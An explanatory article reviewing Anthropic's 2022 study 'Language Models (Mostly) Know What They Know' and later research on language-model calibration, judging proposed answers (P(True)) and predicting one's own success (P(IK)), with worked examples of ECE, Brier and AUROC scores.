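# "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know": Anthropic's 2022 study of calibration and self-knowledge

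## The 2022 study and how it measured calibration

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and 34 colleagues, is a paper from the AI company Anthropic on whether language models can judge their own answers and predict which questions they will get right. They posted it on 11 July 2022 and last revised it that November. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

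The 2022 study was motivated by honesty, which it treated as an umbrella term covering calibration and self-knowledge. An honest system has to report how sure it is, and it cannot do that accurately unless it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. If a model gives a wrong date in the same confident tone as a right one, and nothing inside the model separates the two cases, rewarding it for candour won't help much.

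The study first examines calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. It then examines P(True), the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct, and finally P(IK), for "I know", the probability a model gives, before answering, that it will answer correctly. Calibration comes first because the other two parts depend on it. If a model's probabilities are trustworthy when it picks from a list, then "is this answer right?" can be posed as a choice between true and false, and the probability on "true" can be used to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct.

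### The models and the questions

Almost all the models in the study were base models, which developers train only to predict text. Only one brief experiment used a model that had gone through post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The main results therefore concern systems unlike the chatbots most people use. The models came in four sizes, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each had trained on 850 billion tokens, and about a tenth of the data was code.

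Temperature, one of two settings that matter throughout, flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. Applying it means raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. An 80/20 split flattens to roughly 67/33 at temperature 2 and sharpens to roughly 94/6 at temperature 0.5.

The other setting is the number of worked examples in the prompt. A few-shot prompt contains some, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Examples particularly help a base model, which only continues text, because they show what sort of text should come next. Kadavath and colleagues drew their examples at random from the test being run.

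For multiple choice they used every such task in BIG Bench, a very large collaborative collection of tests, along with four other sets:

- MMLU, with four-option questions in 57 subjects
- TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions
- QuALITY, with questions about long passages
- LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning

The later experiments used open-ended questions covering trivia (TriviaQA), missing words in passages (Lambada), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8k) and programming (HumanEval, plus Python functions collected from GitHub).

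### Three ways to score confidence

A model is calibrated if, of the answers to which it gives 70%, about 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces this to one number. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

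ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |share right − average confidence|

Zero is perfect. The Brier score works answer by answer. It takes the difference between the probability p and the outcome o (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it, and averages:

Brier = average of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gives every answer a 50% probability scores 0.25. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

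Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A reports 80% confidence in every answer. All its answers fall in one group, with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is 0.20. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.28. Its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Model B gives 90% on the six right answers and 70% on the four wrong ones. It is underconfident by 0.10 on the right answers and overconfident by 0.70 on the wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.34, which is worse than Model A's. But its Brier score of (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.202 is better than Model A's, and its AUROC is a perfect 1. A third model, Model C, gives 60% every time.

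| Model | Confidence given | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% always | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% if right, 70% if wrong | 0.34 | 0.202 | 1 |
| C | 60% always | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and vice versa. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Discarding Model B's answers below 80% removes all the wrong ones and keeps all the right ones, even though its percentages are poorly calibrated. Model B is also easier to fix, since relabelling its two confidence levels would calibrate it, while no relabelling would make Model C's percentages distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

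For their calibration charts, Kadavath and colleagues pooled the probabilities of every option, right and wrong, and sorted them into ten groups of equal size. For the ECE, they used only the most probable option for each question, which they note gives a larger error than using all the options.

### Lettered multiple-choice questions

The first experiment used a plain format. With a made-up question, it looks like this:

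> Question: Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?
> Choices:
> (A) Venus
> (B) Mercury
> (C) Mars
> Answer:

The model's next token should be one of the letters, and the probabilities on the letters are its confidence in the options.

Showing the model the options fixes the wording of each answer. Without them, the model's belief that the planet is Mercury would be spread over "Mercury", "The planet Mercury", "It's Mercury" and many other continuations, and the probability of any one of these wouldn't be the probability that Mercury is right. Labeling the options with letters also helps, because each answer is then a single token. Calibration was poorer in BIG Bench's default format, which shows the options without letters, so the model must write out its choice in full.

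In the lettered format, the largest models were well calibrated across BIG Bench as a whole. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was typically good zero-shot and better with five examples. It was also good on LogiQA, which was hard for the models, and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Some individual tasks were exceptions, and the appendix shows several large tasks with fairly bad calibration. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks, so a model could do poorly on a subject and still be well calibrated on it.

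*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why training on text prediction would produce calibration. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a class of two-option questions and right on 60% of them. Its average penalty is about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to about 0.673, even if the model learned nothing new about the subject. Long training should find easy improvements like this one. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that real base models get close to this point, and they have partial theory and a good deal of experimental support for that assumption.

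For their account to hold, the model must also be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. This is trivial with lettered options, because the answer is the next token.

Results from newer base models largely agree with the 2022 result, though the improvement with size looks less consistent. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight base models on lettered MMLU questions and found ECEs between 0.040 and 0.103. They counted all four options and used groups of equal width, so their figures don't compare directly with the 2022 charts. The larger model had the lower error in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. In Gemma 3, the larger model had the higher error, with 0.103 at 27 billion parameters and 0.062 at 4 billion.

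The size trend disappears with open-ended questions. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. On this measure, base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, and more capable models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. Part of the 2022 trend may have come from larger models handling lettered answer choices better, rather than from knowing better what they knew.

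### What a list gives away

Probabilities over a list of options must sum to one, so the model only has to compare the options with each other. Someone who never learned which planet is innermost, but can rule out Venus and Mars, will confidently and correctly choose Mercury from a list of the three. That confidence is justified, but it isn't evidence that they knew the answer before they saw the list.

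*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's multiple-choice score comes from eliminating wrong options. It merged the twenty options from five questions about the same passage into one list and had the model match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should score just as well this way. On QuALITY, one of the 2022 test sets, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The losses vanished when the wrong options in the list came from unrelated passages, so the longer prompt did not cause them. The paper did not test the 2022 models, but if weak models depend on elimination this heavily, the 2022 models probably did too.

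Some multiple-choice questions can be answered from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on a later two-option version of TruthfulQA.

Reading list probabilities as separate verdicts on each option has a further problem. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) studied three "decision models", commercial systems that return a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. Given five identical copies of a correct option, they should have put 20% on each. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities given to the copies ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset. An option's probability can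 therefore be low merely because another option received more of the total. When every option was wrong, two of the three systems still chose one, with average confidence between 49% and 87%.

### None of the above

To examine this difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question (option D on MMLU) with "none of the above". The new option was correct only where the original D had been, and on those questions the model had to reject the three remaining answers.

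Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on option D became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely. Neither five nor twenty worked examples corrected this. The authors found this surprising, since the examples should show that the option is sometimes right.

Part of the damage may come from the questions themselves. If "none of the above" replaces the right answer, "a fetus", but "an embryo" is still on the list, it is debatable whether "none of the above" is correct. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give this example in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. They screened out such cases and tested 28 newer models on MMLU. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, accuracy stayed near normal. When it replaced the right one, accuracy fell by 30–50% in large and small models alike, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. So the models had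 trouble rejecting all the other options. The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer first and then notice that it is missing.

People also do worse on such questions, and training helps less than it first seems to. Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them, and its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. At least some of the gain seems to come from the model picking "none of the above" more often.

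The weakness had shrunk by late 2026 but remained. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the right option from mathematics questions, told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid, and set a penalty for wrong choices. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of these and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%, even though the models knew the right answers, or at least could reliably find them when they were listed.

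### True or false

The second variation did away with the list of rivals. The model saw a question with one supplied answer and had to judge it:

> Question: Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?
> Proposed Answer: Mercury
> Is the proposed answer:
> (A) True
> (B) False
> The proposed answer is:

Kadavath and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into two true/false questions, one proposing the correct answer and the other a wrong option chosen at random. On BIG Bench, the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 or 1, where it was overconfident. Results on MMLU were similar, and both accuracy and calibration improved as models became more capable.

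This is better evidence of knowledge than the lettered test. The model has only one answer to judge, so it can't succeed by picking the least bad option and needs some standard for "correct" that applies to a single answer. Chandak and colleagues roughly measured the difference by grading a model's free-form answers to hard mathematics problems and checking how well other test formats agreed with those grades, question by question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, picking from a list scored 0.26 and judging every option separately scored 0.43, which is still far from equivalent to producing the answer.

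As Model C suggests, good calibration on these judgements should be interpreted with caution. Half of the proposed answers in the 2022 test were true, so a model that said 50% to everything would have been perfectly calibrated. The rising accuracy rules this out for the 2022 results, but similar behaviour is sometimes possible in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had base models judge each of the four MMLU options on its own, and the ECEs ranged from 0.02 to 0.19. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had the lowest ECE, 0.021, and a Brier score of 0.188. But one option in four is correct, so answering 25% every time would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma's judgements therefore carried almost no information about which answers were right. Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters had nearly the same ECE, 0.027, but its Brier score was 0.099, which requires distinguishing right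 answers from wrong ones.

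## P(True): judging a proposed answer

The true/false questions in the calibration tests used answers that people had written. Outside a test, a model has to come up with its own answer, so Kadavath and colleagues turned the same format on answers that the model itself had produced. The method has three steps:

1. Give the model a question and sample an answer at temperature 1.
2. Put the question and that answer into a new prompt, followed by the options (A) True and (B) False.
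3. Read the probability the model gives to (A) as its next token. That number is P(True).

If the model answers "Venus" when asked to name the innermost planet, and then gives option (A), "True", a probability of 30%, P(True) for that answer is 0.3.

A model should find it harder to judge answers it sampled itself than answers from a test, where a wrong option picked at random is often easy to dismiss. Its own wrong answers were already plausible to the model, and the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake may also keep it from detecting the mistake.

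A variant of the prompt shows the model more of its own attempts. In the paper's example, the question asks for the third president of the United States, and five sampled answers follow under the label "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The prompt then asks the model to judge one of them, James Monroe. Monroe is a plausible answer on his own, but the list shows that he was only one of several guesses and that Jefferson, the correct answer, was the only name sampled twice.

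### Results on five kinds of task

Kadavath and colleagues tried the method on the open-ended questions described earlier, which ranged from trivia to programming. For the maths problems, the model judged the whole written solution, not just the final number.

The runs that the researchers call zero-shot used a fixed prompt with six hand-written examples, none of them from the test itself. This was the first prompt they tried. With it, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher P(True) to right answers than to wrong ones, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. They were typically close to 50%, and almost all the arithmetic answers scored above 50%.

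Twenty examples from the same test mainly corrected the model's calibration and improved AUROC less. Much like Model B in the earlier example, the model already ranked its answers fairly well, but its percentages needed adjusting. Graded examples probably help because they show how often answers to that sort of question are right.

The five sampled answers improved results on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with maths solutions and programs. Combining them with twenty examples gave the best Brier score on every task. For the largest model, answers with P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

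### Does checking improve faster than answering?

The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on answers with a P(True) above 50% grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues inferred that as models become more capable, they get better at verifying answers relative to generating them.

The growing gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the gap can grow when the answers improve but the judging doesn't. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a model is right 2% of the time, about 7.5% of the answers the judge accepts will be right, a gap of less than 6 points. If a better model is right 20% of the time, 50% of the answers the same judge accepts will be right, a gap of 30 points.

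Brier scores did not show the larger models' better judgement on arithmetic, maths and programming questions, because the smaller models got almost all of these questions wrong. A model that is right 2% of the time can get an excellent Brier score of 0.02 by giving every answer a zero probability of being correct.

A cross-model experiment gives better evidence. The researchers had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size, and measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on how many answers are right. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. So a larger model judging its own answers has a harder task than a smaller model judging its own, and it still did better. This is good evidence that checking improves with size. Whether it improves faster than answering is harder to say, because there is no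 fixed way to convert a gain in AUROC into a gain in accuracy.

The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 post-trained models check one another's solutions, writing out their reasoning before each verdict. The stronger the model that wrote the solutions, the fewer of its errors the checkers caught. Models that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at checking solutions to problems of medium difficulty, but not to the easiest ones, and the benefit was limited on the hardest ones.

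How much easier checking is than answering depends on the task. Multiplying two primes to check a factorisation is much easier than finding them, but checking a long multiplication takes about as much work as doing it. For facts, the difference can change during training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, but with enough exposure the gap usually closed. Further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than recognition. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both versions as correct.

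Davidson and colleagues saw the same stages in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much is written about them. For facts, then, the advantage of checking seems to appear only during one stage of learning. The 2022 models may have been at that stage for many facts, which would fit the trivia results without implying that the advantage keeps growing.

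### The spread of a model's answers

Another way to detect doubt is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answer changes. Kadavath and colleagues tested this too. They drew 200 answers per question and estimated the entropy of the answers:

H = average of −log P(answer | question)

Entropy is low when the model keeps giving the same answer and high when its answers vary. On trivia, it was lower on average for questions the model got right. On programming problems, it became a less reliable sign of correctness as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, but often with many different correct programs, so entropy could be high because the model had several good solutions. Anthropic's researchers concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer.

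Short answers have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a model answers the planet question with "Mercury" four times, "It's Mercury" three times and "The planet Mercury" three times. The entropy over these exact texts is 1.09, using natural logarithms. A second model answers "Mercury" four times, "Venus" three times and "Mars" three times. Its entropy is also 1.09, although only the second model is uncertain about which planet is correct.

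*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first groups the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and those that do go in the same group. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. In the example, the first model's entropy falls to 0 and the second's stays at 1.09. These figures come from counting the answers in each group, which works about as well as using their probabilities.

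Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on 30 combinations of model and task, using post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over exact texts. P(True) scored lower than semantic entropy even though its prompt included the sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples, while semantic entropy used no graded examples. The researchers took this to mean that models are even better at knowing what they don't know than the 2022 study had argued, but that asking them directly doesn't reveal this knowledge. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may be more competitive in very capable models.

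Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all ten answers, the entropy is 0. P(True) could in principle flag such an answer, since it doesn't depend on disagreement between answers. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

Later comparisons mostly favour semantic entropy over P(True). In one set of results from *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), semantic entropy beat P(True) on all five question sets, by 0.05 on biomedical questions and by 0.27 on maths word problems. But *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.75 for P(True) and 0.56 for semantic entropy with Llama 2 on TriviaQA. Some of this inconsistency may come from how semantic entropy groups answers.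 *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) raised its average AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726 just by changing the test for whether two answers agree.

### When the answer is marked as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested how post-training changes P(True) by running the same option-by-option MMLU test on the base and post-trained versions of the six models discussed earlier. The table gives their calibration errors. Its last column shows how much higher the post-trained models' P(True) was when the answer appeared as the model's own rather than the user's.

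| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Added confidence in "own" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 13.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 11.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 16.4 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 7.0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 31.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 15.8 points |
| Average | 0.096 | 0.288 | 15.8 points |

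Calibration got worse in every model after post-training. The most extreme case was the smaller Gemma, whose judgements went from almost uninformative in the base version to confidently wrong. Its Brier score was 0.65, far worse than answering 50% every time. The chat format was not the main cause, since the average error was still 0.27 when the researchers ran the post-trained models without it.

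The format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant, does matter for the last column. The researchers put the same answer in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn and then asked whether it was correct. P(True) averaged 15.8 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference was 18.1 points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage and 26.8 when they used phrases such as "very high". Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect.

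In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models had no way to tell their own text from text someone else had supplied, and thought this might make self-evaluation harder. The newer result suggests that, at least for post-trained models, not knowing who wrote the text helps with self-evaluation.

The researchers supplied all four options in the MMLU test, including wrong ones that the model would never have chosen. So the experiment measures the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own, and doesn't show that models recognise their own writing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. That would be reasonable if the model had really given the answer, but here it hadn't. The label also raised P(True) outside multiple choice, by 19.5 points on school maths problems and 7.5 points on MMLU questions without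 listed options. In GPT-5.2, the difference on ordinary MMLU was 7.6 points.

Their remedy is to paste the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it. This lowered the calibration error of P(True) by 0.098 on average, but made almost no difference for the smaller Qwen3 model.

Whether the model wrote the answer itself may matter less when it can see a long chain of reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that models accepted answers at similar rates whether they were judging their own work or acting as an outside judge, and that the visible reasoning misled them in both roles.

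### Tables and small models

Two tests from 2026 gave seemingly conflicting results on whether P(True) still works. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, April 2026) tested it on questions about Wikipedia tables. Its AUROC was not far above chance (0.5), at 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.57 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini. For Llama, semantic entropy and agreement between samples both reached about 0.75. On TableBench, a harder set of table questions, P(True) ranged from 0.42 to 0.77. The lowest score, again from Gemini, is below chance, which means wrong answers tended to get higher P(True) scores than right ones.

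*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, September 2026) tested three models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, academic subjects and medicine. Their AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.73. GPT-4.1 did no better, at 0.62 to 0.71, and GPT-OSS-120B performed at chance on all three sets.

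Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation is about equally reliable across model sizes. But they compare models using whichever of nine scoring methods did best for each model and dataset, which makes every model look better and hides failures like GPT-OSS-120B's. That model's best score on each dataset came from the probability of the answer's text, which involves no self-evaluation. The results do show that a small model can rank its answers moderately well and that a large one may not.

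The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- **The task.** Table questions often require counting or comparing entries. A wrong total looks just like a right one, and checking it means doing the work again. The small-model tests relied more on remembered facts.
- **The wording.** Voss asked "Is your answer correct?" in a separate turn, which marks the answer as the model's own. Kapikiran and colleagues presented a "proposed answer" with no author, as in 2022, but asked whether it was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". A true but unhelpful answer could fail that test, so the result isn't strictly a probability of being correct.
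- **The models.** Four of Voss's five models date from 2024, and most of those in the September test are newer.

Neither test varied these things one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures, because four of the five models on TableBench scored between 0.62 and 0.77, about the same as the small models.

P(True) can still be useful in combination with another confidence measure when it ranks answers poorly by itself. Voss also measured confidence by giving a model the same table in four file formats and checking whether its answer stayed the same. Combining P(True) with this measure raised the AUROC for all three models tested, though only by 0.007 to 0.013.

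## P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) requires an answer to judge. P(IK), the model's probability that it will answer correctly, needs only the question.

P(IK) is a model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues took the true value to be the share of correct answers when the model answers the question many times at temperature 1. Two models can therefore give different values for the same question and both be right, if one usually answers it correctly and the other usually fails. P(True) instead concerns a particular answer, such as "Mercury" for the innermost planet, whose correctness doesn't depend on which model proposed it.

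### Training a model to predict its own success

The researchers considered having the model state its confidence in words, choosing from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. They hoped that worked examples would help this version on unfamiliar tasks, saw no major gains in early experiments, and set it aside. Instead they added a new output to the model, a "value head", which produces a single probability. The training had three steps:

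1. Sample 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and mark each one right or wrong.
2. Turn the marks into labels. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training data gets 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".
3. Train the whole model, including the new output, to predict the label, reading the output at the last token of the question.

The contradictory labels are deliberate. If 20 of the 30 copies are labelled correct and 10 incorrect, and p is the model's P(IK), the total penalty is −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 20/30, or about 0.67, so training pushes P(IK) towards the share of right answers rather than towards 0 or 1.

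Under this measure, a model knows the answer to a question if it usually gives an accepted one, so lucky guessing can count as knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. (A composite integer is a whole number above 1 that isn't prime.) Seventy-four of the hundred numbers are composite, so a model that picks at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, even if it has no idea what "composite" means.

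### New kinds of question

The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Out-of-distribution questions, of kinds absent from the training data, were a harder test. Kadavath and colleagues compared a predictor trained on trivia alone with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions. For the scores below, they counted a question as known if more than half of the model's answers to it were correct.

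| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia helped on all the other tasks, but unevenly. Arithmetic had the best score, but it may be the least informative about self-knowledge. The problems ranged from sums like 36 plus 32 to subtractions with four-digit numbers, so a predictor could rank them fairly well by the length of the numbers alone.

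Calibration on new tasks was often poor, and the models were usually underconfident. On the missing-word questions, the predictor trained on trivia gave every question a low probability. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

Broader training improved every score in the table. But that training included arithmetic, missing-word and code questions, so the gains on those tasks don't show better transfer. Only the maths word problems were new to both predictors. On those, AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 and calibration improved, although predictions went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

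### Sources and hints

The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the predictor had never trained on questions with an article attached. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

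The researchers also tested how hints affected P(IK) on maths word problems. Good hints were worked solutions that led to the right answer, and showing more of the solution generally raised P(IK). Bad hints, which were the model's own failed attempts, produced lower values than good hints but still partly misled the predictor. Irrelevant hints, taken from other problems, lowered P(IK).

P(IK) reflects whether a model can answer a question using the information in its prompt as well as what it has memorised. The predictor responds sensibly to useful information, but this doesn't show that it has learned anything particular to its own model, since any competent reader could see that an article about the Idaho hall of fame helps with the rodeo question.

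### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A predictor that had only learned to recognise questions that are hard for almost everyone would still get a good AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tested for it with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. One, called the "curated" model here, was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. The other, the "web" model, was trained on one pass through that dataset, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

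The curated model and the web model each learned to predict their own success on trivia. The researchers then looked only at test questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The curated model got 650 of these right, and the web model got the other 826.

| | Only the curated model was right | Only the web model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Curated model's average P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
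| Web model's average P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) values to the questions it could answer itself. If the values reflected only a shared scale of difficulty, both models would have given higher values to the same group of questions. But the difference was only about 6 percentage points, so most of what P(IK) measured on these questions was not specific to the model.

Even the part of P(IK) that is specific to one model might not be self-knowledge. A predictor trained on the web model's results could learn, for example, that this model does well on pop music, but another model could learn the same thing from those results. The researchers therefore trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own. Both models predicted the curated model's success with an AUROC of 0.863. The web model predicted its own success better than the curated model did, with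 an AUROC of 0.872 versus 0.846. The results were similar on questions where the models differed.

Kadavath and colleagues called these results mixed but encouraging. One possible explanation is that only the web model has an advantage in predicting itself. Another is that both models have a self-advantage of about 0.013 and the web model is also a better predictor in general by about the same amount, so the two effects cancel in one comparison and add up in the other.

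### Can another model predict it just as well?

The swapped training tested for privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's own correctness that another model can't recover by reading the same question. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of it in newer, post-trained models. In that study, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B predicted their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success more accurately, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

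Removing the answers took away that advantage and turned the task into a version of P(IK). Llama, trained to predict its own success, was right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen, trained to do the same, was right 78.2%. The researchers saw similar patterns in other model families and without any training.

These percentages are poorly suited to detecting a small advantage in predicting one's own success. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted success would have scored about as well as either model.

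Xiao and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, this time showing it the answers. It then predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when trained only on its own results. Some of the improvement may come from having more data, but a model with strong private information about itself should have gained less from training on other models' results.

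As in the 2022 study, the pooled predictor still ranked answers well on a new dataset but was less well calibrated. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other predictor. Adjusting its percentages with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

If Xiao and colleagues are right, an outsider given the same record of the model's past successes and failures could predict its success equally well. The model's P(IK) score can still be accurate and useful, but it wouldn't show that the model had consulted its own knowledge.

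Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reply that this kind of comparison hides the signal. Pairs of their three models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. When two models agree that often, information that predicts whether one will succeed predicts the other's success nearly as well.

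Researchers later trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity as it processes a question to predict whether a model will answer correctly. Some probes predicted a model's success from its own activity and others from a different model's. On the full test sets, using a model's own activity gave no reliable advantage. Of the three models, only Gemma showed an advantage on factual questions. However, Gemma's activity was usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so it may just be a better guide to how difficult a question is.

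The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models had different results. On factual questions, probes of a model's own activity now did better in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, typically closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. They had no advantage in maths. The factual advantage was absent in the models' early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal that builds up as a model retrieves something from memory.

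The advantage is real but small in absolute terms. In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the probe on Gemma's own activity scored 0.034 higher than the best outside probe on TriviaQA, or 6.8% of the outside probe's distance from a perfect score. These figures imply scores of about 0.50 for the outside probe, which is chance level, and about 0.53 for Gemma's own. Using the best layer instead of an average over layers raises Gemma's score to about 0.56.

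Testing only on questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign of the other model's own success predicts the wrong result. The experiment is good evidence that model-specific information exists, but that information would help less on ordinary questions than the experiment suggests. The full test sets showed little or no benefit.

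Agreement between models can't explain the weak results of 2022, because Kadavath and colleagues had already separated out the questions on which their models differed. Their experiments and the 2026 probes both suggest that a model's prediction that it knows a fact contains a little information that only that model has. For maths, the prediction seems closer to a judgement about whether similar models can solve that sort of problem.

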